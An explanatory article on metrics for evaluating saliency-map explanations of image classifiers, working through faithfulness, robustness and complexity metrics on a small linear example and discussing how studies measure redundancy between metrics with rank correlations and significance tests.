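# Redundancy among evaluation metrics for saliency explanations

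## What do faithfulness, robustness and complexity metrics calculate?

A saliency map (or attribution map) is an array of scores for how important each feature of an input is to one prediction of a machine-learning model. In image classification, the features are usually pixels, and people view the map as a heatmap laid over the picture. An explanation method computes the map from a model and an input, and researchers have proposed dozens of such methods.

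Most saliency methods for images are of three kinds. Gradient methods, such as Integrated Gradients, differentiate the model's output with respect to the input, so a pixel scores highly when changing it would change the output a lot. Class-activation methods, such as Grad-CAM, take a weighted sum of a convolutional layer's activation maps, with weights that depend on the class being explained. Perturbation methods, such as RISE, repeatedly mask parts of the input and compute each pixel's score from the resulting changes in the output.

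Explanation methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Someone therefore has to choose which map to believe without a known correct explanation to compare it with. The label "dog" on a photograph lets us check the classifier's prediction, but no comparable label shows whether the classifier relied on the ears. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, point out that only perfect knowledge of the model would supply true labels for explanations. Even a dataset built so that the relevant features are known may not help, because the trained model may have relied on others.

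Researchers have therefore scored maps indirectly, by properties a good map should have. Stassin, Corduant and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers*, attribute the large number of metrics to this missing ground truth. A metric here is a formula that scores the quality of a saliency map or an explanation method. The PyPI page for *Quantus*, a widely used Python library of metrics, lists more than 35 and groups them into families by the property they are meant to measure. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour on an input. Robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Complexity is how widely an explanation spreads its importance scores, so a concise map has low complexity. Other families include randomisation metrics, which scramble the model or switch the class and check whether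 the map changes, and localisation metrics, which check whether high scores fall inside a marked region such as the object's outline.

Researchers use these scores to configure explanation methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for instance, tries every combination of network layer and formula for several methods and uses Quantus metrics on a validation set to choose among them.

### A model small enough to check by hand

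Take a model with four features and the output

$$f(x) = 4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4.$$

The input is all ones, so the output is 10. The map to evaluate is $a = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$.

This map is about as accurate as a saliency map can be. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that several well-known methods coincide on a linear model, including Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, and occlusion of one feature at a time. Here they all give $(4, 3, 2, 1)$, and dividing by the total gives $a$.

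Most faithfulness metrics need to "remove" features, but a neural network has no way to represent a missing pixel. The evaluator therefore replaces each removed feature with a baseline value, which is zero in the example. For images, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, tried black, white, random and uniform values. Other options are the average of the training data, a blurred copy of the image, or a fill-in from a generative model. The choice affects the scores, and no option is obviously correct. Below, $x_{S\to b}$ is the input with the features in the set $S$ replaced by the baseline value $b$.

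### Faithfulness by matching scores to changes in output

Many faithfulness metrics treat the saliency map as a prediction of how removing features will affect the model's output, and compare that prediction with the actual output.

The simplest version removes one feature at a time. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola recorded the drop in the predicted class's probability after each removal and correlated the drops with the relevance scores. The metric now goes by the name Faithfulness Estimate:

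$$\operatorname{corr}_i\big(a_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{i\to b})\big).$$

Higher is better. In the example the drops are 4, 3, 2 and 1, exactly proportional to the scores, so the correlation is 1.

Single removals can miss a lot. If a bright patch supports a prediction, deleting any one of its pixels may do nothing, since the neighbours carry the same information, while deleting the whole patch sinks the output. Faithfulness Correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined, removes random subsets of a fixed size and compares totals:

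$$\operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S} a_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{S\to b})\Big).$$

Higher is again better, and the example again scores 1 because each pair's drop is ten times its total score: the pair $\{1,2\}$ has a total score of 0.7 and a drop of 7, and the pair $\{3,4\}$ has 0.3 and 3. An image has too many subsets to try them all, so evaluators sample. The *Metrics* documentation for BEExAI, another evaluation library, gives a default of 20 draws of 20% of the features. Bhatt and colleagues concede that a sample may give an inaccurate estimate.

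Ancona and colleagues had already used the same correlation under the name Sensitivity-n. Strictly speaking, Sensitivity-n is a property that a method either has or lacks. A method has it when, for every subset of $n$ features, the scores add up to exactly the change in output:

$$\sum_{i\in S} a_i = f(x)-f(x_{S\to 0}) \quad\text{for all } S \text{ with } |S|=n.$$

None of the methods studied can satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot record interactions. In practice, the metric is therefore the correlation between the summed attributions of the removed features and the resulting change in output, and a higher correlation is better. The original experiments drew a hundred random subsets for each $n$, varied $n$ from one to about 80% of the features, and averaged the results over a thousand inputs. Faithfulness Correlation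 and the Faithfulness Estimate are the same calculation at different settings. The first uses a single value of $n$, and the second uses $n=1$ and visits every feature.

Infidelity swaps the correlation for a squared error. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, subtract a random perturbation $I$ from the input and calculate

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}a-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

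Lower infidelity is better, and zero is perfect. Unlike a correlation, the squared error depends on the scale of the map. Suppose $I$ removes one of the four features, each with equal probability. The map $(4,3,2,1)$ then has infidelity 0, while the rescaled map $(0.4,0.3,0.2,0.1)$ has about 6.08. The map $(1,2,3,4)$ scores better than the rescaled map, at 5, even though it ranks the features in reverse order. The correlation metrics give the reversed map −1 and the rescaled map 1. How the evaluator normalises maps before scoring them can therefore affect the infidelity score as much as the maps themselves.

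The choice of perturbation $I$ also partly determines which explanation scores best. Yeh and colleagues showed that if $I$ is a vanishingly small change to one feature, the plain gradient is the optimal explanation. If $I$ removes one whole feature, the optimum (after multiplication by the input) is occlusion. If $I$ removes a subset of features chosen at random in a particular way, it is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out credit.

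Monotonicity Correlation works with ranks. An-phi Nguyen and María Rodríguez Martínez introduced it in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020). In the wording of the PyPI page it is the Spearman rank correlation between the absolute scores and the uncertainty in the probability estimate:

$$\rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(|a_i|,\,u_i\big),$$

where $u_i$ is the uncertainty that goes with feature $i$. Higher is better. If the four features vary by equal amounts, not knowing $x_1$ leaves the most doubt about the output and not knowing $x_4$ the least, so the example scores 1. Because of the absolute values, flipping the sign of every score in a map would leave this metric unchanged, whereas it would turn a Faithfulness Correlation of 1 into −1.

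### Faithfulness by removing or restoring features in order

The remaining faithfulness metrics use the map only as a ranking, with the actual sizes of the scores thrown away.

Pixel Flipping, which many papers call Deletion, removes features from the most important to the least and tracks the output. In the example the curve is 10, 6, 3, 1, 0. The usual summary is the area under it,

$$\sum_k \frac{f_k+f_{k+1}}{2}\,(p_{k+1}-p_k),$$

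where $f_k$ is the output after step $k$ and $p_k$ is the fraction of features gone by then. The area here is 3.75. Lower is better, since removing truly important features should make the output collapse early.

When two methods' curves cross, the better method depends on how many pixels are removed, and a single area-under-the-curve score can hide this. Ancona and colleagues plotted the change in output as pixels were removed from an image of a handwritten zero. Removing the pixels ranked highest by occlusion changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had produced the larger change.

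Region Perturbation and Selectivity do the same with patches in place of single pixels, and Stassin and colleagues left Region Perturbation out of their experiments because it behaves just like Selectivity. The directions are a trap, though. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) scores Region Perturbation by the area over the curve, the average drop from the starting output,

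$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}(f_0-f_k),$$

where $K$ is the number of removal steps and higher is better. *Hidden Monotonicity* reports Pixel Flipping and Selectivity in the Quantus form, where lower is better. Anyone who correlates the two without flipping a sign will find strong disagreement between metrics that in fact agree.

Insertion reverses the Deletion procedure. It starts from an input of baseline values, restores the most important features first, and takes the area under the rising curve, so higher is better. In the example, the curve is 0, 4, 7, 9, 10 and the area is 6.25. Each point is 10 minus the matching point on the deletion curve, so Insertion adds no information to Deletion on this model, whichever saliency map is used. The same holds for any model whose features contribute independently of one another, so the two metrics can provide different information only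 when features interact.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness read off one point from each of these curves. DeYoung and colleagues devised them for text, where an explanation is often a selected set of words $R$. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the definitions:

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(\text{only } R \text{ kept}),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(R \text{ deleted}).$$

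A lower sufficiency score is better because it means the selected words are nearly enough for the prediction, and a higher comprehensiveness score is better because it means the prediction depends on them. For a saliency map, the evaluator takes the top-scoring features as $R$; BEExAI takes the top 30%. With the top two features of the example, sufficiency is 10 − 7 = 3 and comprehensiveness is 10 − 3 = 7. Quantus also has a metric called Sufficiency, but it measures whether inputs with similar explanations get the same predicted label.

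Monotonicity also adds features to a baseline, but from the least important to the most. In the four-feature example, the model's outputs are 0, 1, 3, 6, 10. Stassin and colleagues describe the metric as the extent to which the model's performance rises as features of increasing importance are added. BEExAI describes it as a proportion, with an ideal value of 1 when each feature brings a larger gain than the less important ones. Higher is better under both descriptions, but they can score the same map differently. Every feature in the example raises the output, so any map produces a rising curve, even one that reverses the correct order. Only the correct order produces the growing gains (1, 2, 3, 4) that BEExAI requires for a score of 1.

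ROAD, the last of the group, looks after a weakness in the baseline value itself. A black square in the middle of a photograph is an odd thing for a classifier to meet. ROAD fills the removed pixels with noisy linear imputations, roughly speaking guesses from the surrounding pixels with some noise on top. It then measures

$$\text{ROAD}(k)=\text{accuracy on the test set after imputing each image's top } k \text{ pixels}.$$

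When ROAD removes the most important pixels first, a faster drop in accuracy is better. Accuracy is measured over a whole test set, so ROAD scores an explanation method and can't be computed for a single image or for the four-feature example.

### Robustness metrics rerun the explanation method

Robustness metrics address a concern that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola illustrated by adding Gaussian noise to an image of a handwritten digit. The predicted probability changed by at most 0.0001, but the saliency maps from methods that explain an already trained network changed considerably.

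Write $A(x)$ for the map that a method produces at input $x$. Max-Sensitivity, in the form that Yeh and colleagues gave it, is the largest change within a small radius $r$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\|A(x+\delta)-A(x)\|.$$

Avg-Sensitivity replaces the maximum with the mean over the neighbourhood. Lower is better for both. In practice, evaluators sample a few nearby points at random; Stassin and colleagues and Hedström and colleagues both used ten. Hedström and colleagues also divide the change by the size of the input. Bhatt and colleagues count only neighbours with the same prediction, so a map is not penalised for changing when the prediction changes.

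The Local Lipschitz Estimate, from *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), divides each change in the map by the size of the step that caused it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\frac{\|A(x+\delta)-A(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

Lower values are better for both metrics. Max-Sensitivity can never exceed $r$ times the Lipschitz value, but it can be low when the Lipschitz value is high, because even a modest jump in the map can produce a very large ratio if the step is tiny.

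Relative stability metrics keep the ratio and change what goes underneath:

$$\frac{\text{relative change in the map}}{\text{change in } z}.$$

$z$ is the input for Relative Input Stability, the network's internal activations for Relative Representation Stability, and the output before conversion to probabilities for Relative Output Stability. Lower scores are better. The last two metrics penalize a change in the map less when the model's activations or output, respectively, also changed.

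Robustness metrics differ from the other families because they depend on what a method would produce at nearby inputs, which can't be determined from a single map. In the four-feature model, the gradient is $(4,3,2,1)$ at every input, so a method that reports the gradient has a Max-Sensitivity of 0. The method that multiplies gradient by input also reports $(4,3,2,1)$ at the input in question, but if $x_1$ rises by 0.1, its first score rises to 4.4. Within a radius of 0.1, its Max-Sensitivity is 0.4 and its Lipschitz value is 4. Every faithfulness metric that scores the map would still treat the two methods identically at this input, because their maps are the same.

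Stassin and colleagues needed about 22 hours to score a single slow explanation method on Avg-Sensitivity with ten samples, running five jobs in parallel on an older graphics card. A second metric that yields the same ranking adds computing time but no new information.

Robustness is also trivial to maximise. Yeh and colleagues note that a method that returns the same map for every input gets a perfect score on Max-Sensitivity but explains nothing. In most of their experiments, moderate smoothing, which averages a method's maps over nearby inputs, improved both sensitivity and infidelity, so robustness and faithfulness metrics are not wholly separate in practice.

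### Complexity metrics use nothing but the map

Complexity metrics can be calculated without a model or altered inputs. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes complexity as the mental effort an explanation requires of its user, and observes that the formulas measure some notion of size.

Sparseness is the Gini index, familiar from the study of income inequality. Sort the absolute scores from smallest to largest and calculate

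$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{D}(2i-D-1)\,a_i}{D\sum_{i=1}^{D}a_i},$$

where $D$ is the number of features. A map with equal scores everywhere gets 0. Higher is better. For the example the numerator is −0.3 − 0.2 + 0.3 + 1.2 = 1 and the denominator is 4, so the index is 0.25. The most concentrated map possible on four features, with everything on one of them, gets 0.75; the ceiling approaches 1 only as the number of features grows. (Hedström and colleagues also print a version with an extra factor of $D-1$ in the denominator, which shrinks all scores alike and leaves rankings as they were for maps of equal size.)

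The metric that shares the family's name, Complexity, is the entropy of the scores once they have been turned into shares of the total:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{D} p_i\ln p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j|a_j|}.$$

Lower scores are better. The example scores about 1.28 nats (the unit of entropy under the natural logarithm). The maximum for four features is about 1.39, which occurs when they have equal shares, and a map with all its weight on one feature scores 0.

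Effective Complexity, as Quantus implements it, counts the features whose absolute score exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\#\{i : |a_i|>\varepsilon\}.$$

A lower count is better. The example scores 3 with a threshold of 0.15 and 2 with a threshold of 0.25. Rescaling the map changes the count but not the Gini index or the entropy.

### The right map and its reverse

The table below compares the example map with a map that has the same four scores in reverse order, so the least important feature gets the highest score. The table omits ROAD and the robustness metrics because they need a dataset or an explanation method.

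| Metric | Better | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate | higher | 1 | −1 |
| Faithfulness Correlation and Sensitivity-n (pairs) | higher | 1 | −1 |
| Monotonicity Correlation | higher | 1 | −1 |
| Infidelity (single removals) | lower | 6.08 | 6.58 |
| Pixel Flipping / Deletion (area) | lower | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| Region Perturbation (AOPC, one feature per region) | higher | 6 | 4 |
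| Insertion (area) | higher | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| Comprehensiveness (top two) | higher | 7 | 3 |
| Sufficiency (top two) | lower | 3 | 7 |
| Monotonicity (share of growing gains) | higher | 1 | 0 |
| Sparseness (Gini index) | higher | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Complexity (entropy, nats) | lower | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Effective Complexity (threshold 0.15) | lower | 3 | 3 |

All the faithfulness metrics rank the right map higher. The difference in infidelity is small because most of the error in both maps comes from the wrong scale. The complexity metrics cannot distinguish between the two maps. These results are roughly what one would expect from the names of the metric families.

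But the model is linear, its features do not interact, and zero is a sensible stand-in for a missing value. A deep network has none of these properties, and faithfulness metrics often give conflicting rankings on real networks. A metric's name is also an unreliable guide to what it measures. The PyPI page warns that a metric may not measure what its author says it does, and gives the example of entropy used as a proxy for complexity. Subhash and colleagues found papers that use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same one. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithfulness" is so underspecified that several conflicting formulas can each be a reasonable interpretation of it.

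*NObSP* (2026), which proposes a new explanation method, reports Faithfulness Correlation for its tabular data and Sparseness throughout. Most readers will take the two numbers as measures of faithfulness and complexity. This is justified only if another metric from the same family would have given similar results. If a family names one property, should its metrics rank explanation methods similarly?

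## How is redundancy between two metrics measured?

Two metrics are redundant when they rank explanations so similarly that the second adds almost no information. Researchers test this by scoring the same saliency maps with both metrics and correlating the scores. Stassin and colleagues describe the procedure most fully in their study of convolutional networks. Choices made at each step can change the result, especially whether researchers correlate the scores across explanation methods or across images.

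### Building the score matrix

Stassin and colleagues ran nine explanation methods and three dummy methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, then scored the maps with 14 metrics. A dummy method is a fake explanation that takes no account of the model. Theirs were random noise, a Sobel filter (which marks edges) and a fixed bright blob in the centre of the image. Twelve methods, 14 metrics and 2,000 images make 336,000 scores for one network. Averaging over the images leaves a matrix with 12 rows and 14 columns:

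$$X_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_j(\text{method } i\text{'s map of image } n),$$

where $s_j$ is the score from metric $j$ and $N$ is the number of images. Each column holds one metric's average scores for the 12 methods, and the test for redundancy compares two columns. The study produced three such matrices: two for ImageNet (with the networks ResNet-50 and VGG-16) and one for CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller pictures.

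The averaging only works if each map has a single, informative number. For Pixel Flipping and Selectivity, that number is the area under the curve. Monotonicity originally returned only true or false, and the result was false for nearly every map. Stassin and colleagues replaced this result with the percentage of steps at which the output rose, because identical scores provide no ranking to compare. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of explanations for models that read documents, kept the true-or-false version. It gave 0 most of the time, and its correlations were undefined on question answering.

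A mean can also mislead when the scores are skewed. Suppose a method gets a Local Lipschitz value, where higher means less stable, of 1 on 1,999 images and 2,000 on the last one. Its mean is about 2, the same as if it had scored 2 on every image. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) found extremely skewed scores in their benchmark, LATEC, and used medians instead of means before ranking the methods.

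The evaluator may change the saliency maps before computing any metric. In LATEC, Klein and colleagues kept only positive importance scores and normalised each map, partly because some metrics have fixed thresholds. Saifullah and colleagues summed the scores within each word or image patch, so that fine-grained gradient maps and coarse perturbation maps had the same units. A correlation between two metrics therefore describes their relationship on maps prepared in a particular way.

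### Pointing every metric the same way

A high Sparseness score and a low Complexity score both mean a concise map, so if the two metrics agree almost perfectly, their raw scores will have a correlation close to −1. Multiplying the scores of every lower-is-better metric by −1 before computing correlations makes agreement appear as a positive correlation. Stassin and colleagues report +0.97 for this pair on ResNet-50, which suggests that they did so.

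Deletion curves are especially easy to get wrong, because the order of pixel removal determines whether a small or large area under the curve is good. A small area is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first, and a large area is good when the least relevant go first. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) used both orders in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*.

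The later study by Stassin and colleagues, on vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), has a conflict of this kind. Pixel Flipping and Selectivity both delete the most important parts first, so a smaller area should be better for both. But Stassin and colleagues write that a larger area is more faithful for Pixel Flipping and a smaller one for Selectivity. They repeat in their results section that all the faithfulness metrics except Selectivity should be maximised, so this isn't a typo. Yet they also explain that in Pixel Flipping a faithful map makes the class score drop early, which would make the area small. They give both directions for Sparseness too, writing in one place that a Gini index near 1 means higher complexity and in another that a high value means lower complexity.

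If the authors flipped the signs of columns according to the written descriptions, every correlation between Pixel Flipping and another metric has the wrong sign. The size of each correlation would still be right, so someone looking only for redundancy could use the absolute value. The error would do more damage to an average rank across all the faithfulness metrics, because the reversed metric would lower the ranks of the best methods.

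### Pearson, Spearman, Kendall and rank distance

Pearson correlation measures how closely two columns follow a straight line. Spearman correlation replaces the scores with ranks and calculates the Pearson correlation of those. Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of methods. A pair is concordant if both metrics put the same method ahead and discordant if they put different ones ahead. Stassin and colleagues used the version called tau-b, which allows for ties:

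$$\tau_b=\frac{p-q}{\sqrt{(p+q+t)(p+q+u)}}.$$

Here $p$ and $q$ count the concordant and discordant pairs, $t$ counts the pairs tied only in the first ranking, and $u$ counts those tied only in the second. Without ties, tau is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant ones. Ties can occur when a metric uses a threshold. In the vision-transformer study, the method SmoothGrad had an average Effective Complexity of exactly zero because none of its importance scores reached the threshold. Any other method whose scores all fell below the threshold would have tied with it.

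The measured redundancy can depend heavily on the choice of correlation coefficient. Suppose one metric gives five methods the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, and another gives them 2, 4, 1, 3 and 100. The two metrics are uncorrelated on the first four methods, but the fifth scores far higher on both. Pearson correlation is above 0.999, Spearman is 0.5 and Kendall's tau is 0.4. Pearson can also understate redundancy when two metrics rank the methods identically but one score is a curved function of the other. Stassin and colleagues chose Kendall because they expected curved relationships.

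Spearman's correlation is more sensitive than Kendall's tau to large moves because it depends on squared differences in rank. If two rankings of 12 methods differ only in that three separate pairs of neighbours have swapped places, tau is 0.91 and Spearman is 0.98. If they differ only in that one method has moved three places, there are still three discordant pairs, so tau is still 0.91, but Spearman falls to 0.96.

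Klein and colleagues also measured the distance between rankings. They call it a Euclidean distance, but their formula squares each rank difference and immediately takes the root again, so it reduces to the average absolute difference:

$$\bar\delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|R_i-R'_i|,$$

where $R_i$ and $R'_i$ are the ranks of method $i$ under the two metrics. They then averaged this over datasets and network architectures. Identical rankings have a distance of zero, but the rest of the scale depends on the number of methods. Two unrelated rankings of 17 methods differ by about 5.6 places on average, and two opposite ones by 8.5. With 14 methods the figures are 4.6 and 7. This is awkward for LATEC, which has 17 methods for image transformers but 14 for convolutional networks, because three of the methods need a transformer's attention weights. Correlations don't have this problem. Klein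 and colleagues ran a Pearson analysis too and got a broadly similar picture, except that it showed some metrics to be negatively related.

LATEC also measures how much one explanation method's ranks vary within a family of metrics. On images, for example, Integrated Gradients came 1st, 1st, 13th, 11th, 12th and 12th on the six robustness metrics. Those ranks have a standard deviation of 5.2, compared with about 4.9 for ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17. Klein and colleagues used Levene's test, which compares variances, to check whether a family's ranks were less spread out than random ones. This approach works well for finding methods that a family's metrics rank inconsistently, but it doesn't identify which two metrics duplicate each other.

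### The 0.9 threshold

Stassin and colleagues call two metrics potentially redundant if tau exceeds 0.9. They chose this high threshold because correlated scores can still differ in important ways. The threshold is a convention, and a coarse one with 12 methods.

Twelve methods form 66 pairs. Without ties, each discordant pair lowers tau by 2/66, or about 0.03. One discordant pair gives a tau of 0.97, two give 0.94, three give 0.91 and four give 0.88. The authors describe their threshold as "fewer than 3 discordant pairs", but it actually allows at most three, since three give a tau of 0.909, which also passes.

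Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity fall on different sides of the redundancy threshold depending on the dataset. Their tau is 0.91 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which counts as potentially redundant, and 0.88 on CIFAR-10, which doesn't. On CIFAR-10, the two metrics disagree about the order of just one more pair of methods out of 66, which is too small a difference to conclude that the relationship between them has changed.

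The threshold is also stricter when fewer methods are ranked. With five methods there are ten pairs, and one discordant pair lowers tau to 0.8, so only identical rankings pass. With 17 methods there are 136 pairs, and up to six can be discordant and the rankings still pass.

Tau also gives every swap the same weight, wherever it occurs in the ranking. It is 0.97 whether two metrics disagree only about which method comes first and which second, or only about which comes 11th and which 12th. Only the disagreement about first place would affect which method someone chooses.

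Some swaps in the rankings may be noise. In the vision-transformer study, all the average Faithfulness Correlation scores, except that of a random map, were within 0.029 of each other. Two versions of one method were so close on that metric that the better one scored higher on only 54% of the images. A different sample of 2,000 photographs could easily reverse their order, and when tau is at the threshold, one reversal is enough to move it across. It is sensible to resample the images many times, recalculate tau each time and report the range.

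### Chance and multiple tests

With so few methods, two unrelated metrics can look related by luck. If every ordering of $n$ methods is equally likely, the standard deviation of tau is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}},$$

which is about 0.22 for 12 methods. Values of 0.2 or 0.3 are therefore unremarkable, and a single test at the usual 5% level needs a tau of roughly 0.45.

Fourteen metrics make 91 pairs, so a researcher who tests them all at the 5% level should expect four or five false positives even if no two metrics are related. Stassin and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni correction to limit the chance of any false positive to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/91, the next with 0.05/90 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The first threshold corresponds to a tau between 0.7 and 0.8.

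They also applied the correction within each family separately. The six faithfulness metrics form only 15 pairs, so the first correlation threshold drops to between 0.6 and 0.7. The same correlation can therefore be significant within its family but not in the full matrix.

A significant result is evidence only that the association isn't zero, which is a much weaker claim than redundancy. With 12 methods, a tau of 0.5 is significant in a single test, yet at that value the two metrics order a quarter of the pairs of methods differently. Establishing redundancy would require evidence that tau is above some high value, and 12 methods can't provide much. If they were a random sample from a larger population of methods in which tau was 0.9, the standard deviation of the sample's tau could be as large as 0.18.

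The methods aren't a random sample. Five of the nine real methods in the convolutional-network study are class-activation methods, which tend to produce similar, blob-like maps. Three are gradient methods, whose maps are sparser. If two metrics both favour sparse maps, they will agree on all 15 pairs of one gradient method and one class-activation method, however they rank the other pairs. Stassin and colleagues suggest using faithfulness metrics to compare methods with similar maps, partly because the sparser gradient maps usually score better.

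### What dummy methods do to the correlation

Dummy methods help catch metrics that give good scores to nonsense, but it is less clear that they belong in the correlation. The tau values of 0.97 and 0.91 indicate that Stassin and colleagues included them, because nine methods form only 36 pairs and can't produce either value without ties.

Three dummies add 30 pairs to those 36: 27 that match a dummy with a real method and three that match two dummies. Suppose two metrics both rank the dummies last in the same order but are unrelated on the real methods, with 18 concordant pairs and 18 discordant ones. Tau is zero for the real methods and 30/66, or 0.45, for all 12, which is about significant on a single test. The increase comes entirely from both metrics ranking random noise below the real explanations, in the same order.

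The effect is also large enough to change whether two metrics are judged redundant. Three discordant pairs among the nine real methods give a tau of 0.83. Adding three dummies on which the metrics agree raises it to 0.91.

A dummy can also lower the correlation. If two metrics agree on everything except one dummy, which ranks first on one metric and last on the other, tau is only 0.67. Something like this happened with the Sobel filter, which did very well on the Local Lipschitz Estimate and badly on Max-Sensitivity. This disagreement is useful to know about, but it is only weak evidence of whether the two metrics would rank the same real method first. The simplest solution is to calculate the correlation both with and without the dummies.

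### Across methods or across images

The correlations discussed so far are method-level, which means they use each method's average score. Image-level correlation holds the method fixed and compares the two metrics' scores across individual images. The two types of correlation can give completely different results. The table below shows invented scores from three metrics, P, Q and R, for four methods on the same four images. Higher scores are better for all three metrics.

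| Method | P, images 1–4 | P mean | Q, images 1–4 | Q mean | R, images 1–4 | R mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 12.5 | 12, 14, 11, 13 | 12.5 | 21, 22, 23, 24 | 22.5 |
| B | 21, 22, 23, 24 | 22.5 | 22, 24, 21, 23 | 22.5 | 41, 42, 43, 44 | 42.5 |
| C | 31, 32, 33, 34 | 32.5 | 32, 34, 31, 33 | 32.5 | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 12.5 |
| D | 41, 42, 43, 44 | 42.5 | 42, 44, 41, 43 | 42.5 | 31, 32, 33, 34 | 32.5 |

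P and Q have identical means for each method, so their method-level correlation is 1, but their image-level correlation within any one method is 0. P and R have a correlation of 0 across methods and 1 across images. These values are the same for Pearson, Spearman and Kendall. Pooling all 16 scores mostly hides the image-level correlations. The pooled Pearson correlation is 0.99 for P and Q and 0.01 for P and R, because scores differ much more between methods than between images.

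For purely algebraic reasons, two real metrics can be perfectly redundant for choosing a method but differ on which individual maps are good. One example is the average height of a deletion curve, where lower is better, and AOPC, which is the starting output minus that height, where higher is better. All methods start from the same images and so have the same average starting output, which means the two metrics must rank the methods identically. Now suppose one method produces maps for two images. On the first image, the output starts at 0.9 and the average height is 0.45, so AOPC is 0.45. On the second, the output starts at 0.4 and the average height is 0.2, so AOPC is 0.2. The first map scores better on AOPC, but the second scores better on average height.

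The relevant level depends on the decision. Someone choosing an explanation method for a product needs the method-level correlation. A doctor judging whether one scan's saliency map is good needs the image-level correlation. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) drew this distinction in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* and concentrated on individual maps. They borrowed the idea of internal consistency from psychological testing, where questions meant to measure the same trait should produce similar scores. For each explanation method, they calculated the Spearman correlation between metrics across images.

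Stassin and colleagues did both analyses in the vision-transformer study. Much like P and R, Sparseness and Complexity were correlated across the images for one method, Transition Attention Maps, but the methods' average scores on the two metrics were not correlated.

Image-level correlations use far more data, so statistical significance is almost useless as a guide. With 2,000 images, the standard deviation of tau under no association is about 0.015, so even a tau of 0.05 is significant. These correlations also reflect any property of an image that raises or lowers both metrics' scores. For example, if the network's initial confidence on an image is low, its output has little room to fall, and every metric based on the size of the drop will tend to give a low score. Some of the correlation may then come from the images rather than the quality of the maps.

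### The six study designs

Most of the evidence on whether metrics agree comes from six studies. Five are from before 2025 and are marked as history in the table. The sixth is from October 2026.

| Study | Period | Explanation methods | Metrics | Data and models | Statistic | Unit of correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsett and colleagues | 2019, history | 4, plus a Sobel filter | AOPC in two removal orders and Faithfulness Estimate, each with two baseline values | CIFAR-10; one convolutional network | Spearman | Images, within one method |
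| Gevaert and colleagues | 2022, history | Backpropagation and perturbation methods, including DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP | 13 | 8 image datasets | Correlation between metric scores | Extends the analysis by Tomsett and colleagues |
| Stassin and colleagues, convolutional networks | 2023, history | 9, plus 3 dummies | 14 | 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10; ResNet-50 and VGG-16 | Kendall's tau-b, Holm–Bonferroni correction | Methods |
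| Stassin and colleagues, vision transformers | 2023, history | 13, one in two versions | 14 | 2,000 ImageNet images; one vision transformer | Kendall's tau-b across methods; correlation of scores across images | Methods, and images within one method |
| Klein and colleagues (LATEC) | 2024, history | 17 | 20 | 9 datasets of images, 3D volumes and point clouds; 3 architectures for each data type | Spread of ranks, rank distance, Pearson | Methods, within each dataset and architecture |
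| Saifullah and colleagues (DocXEval) | October 2026 | 13 | 17; correlations for faithfulness and complexity only | 8 document datasets; 4 models | Spearman | Methods, pooled over datasets and models |

The two studies by Stassin and colleagues are the easiest to compare, since they use the same 14 metrics, the same 2,000 ImageNet images and the same coefficient across methods. Correlations from other studies need to be converted before they can be compared. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of only about 0.42, and a tau of 0.9 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.99. A Spearman correlation of 0.9 in DocXEval would therefore be well below the threshold that Stassin and colleagues set for redundancy.

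## Are the complexity metrics and the robustness metrics redundant?

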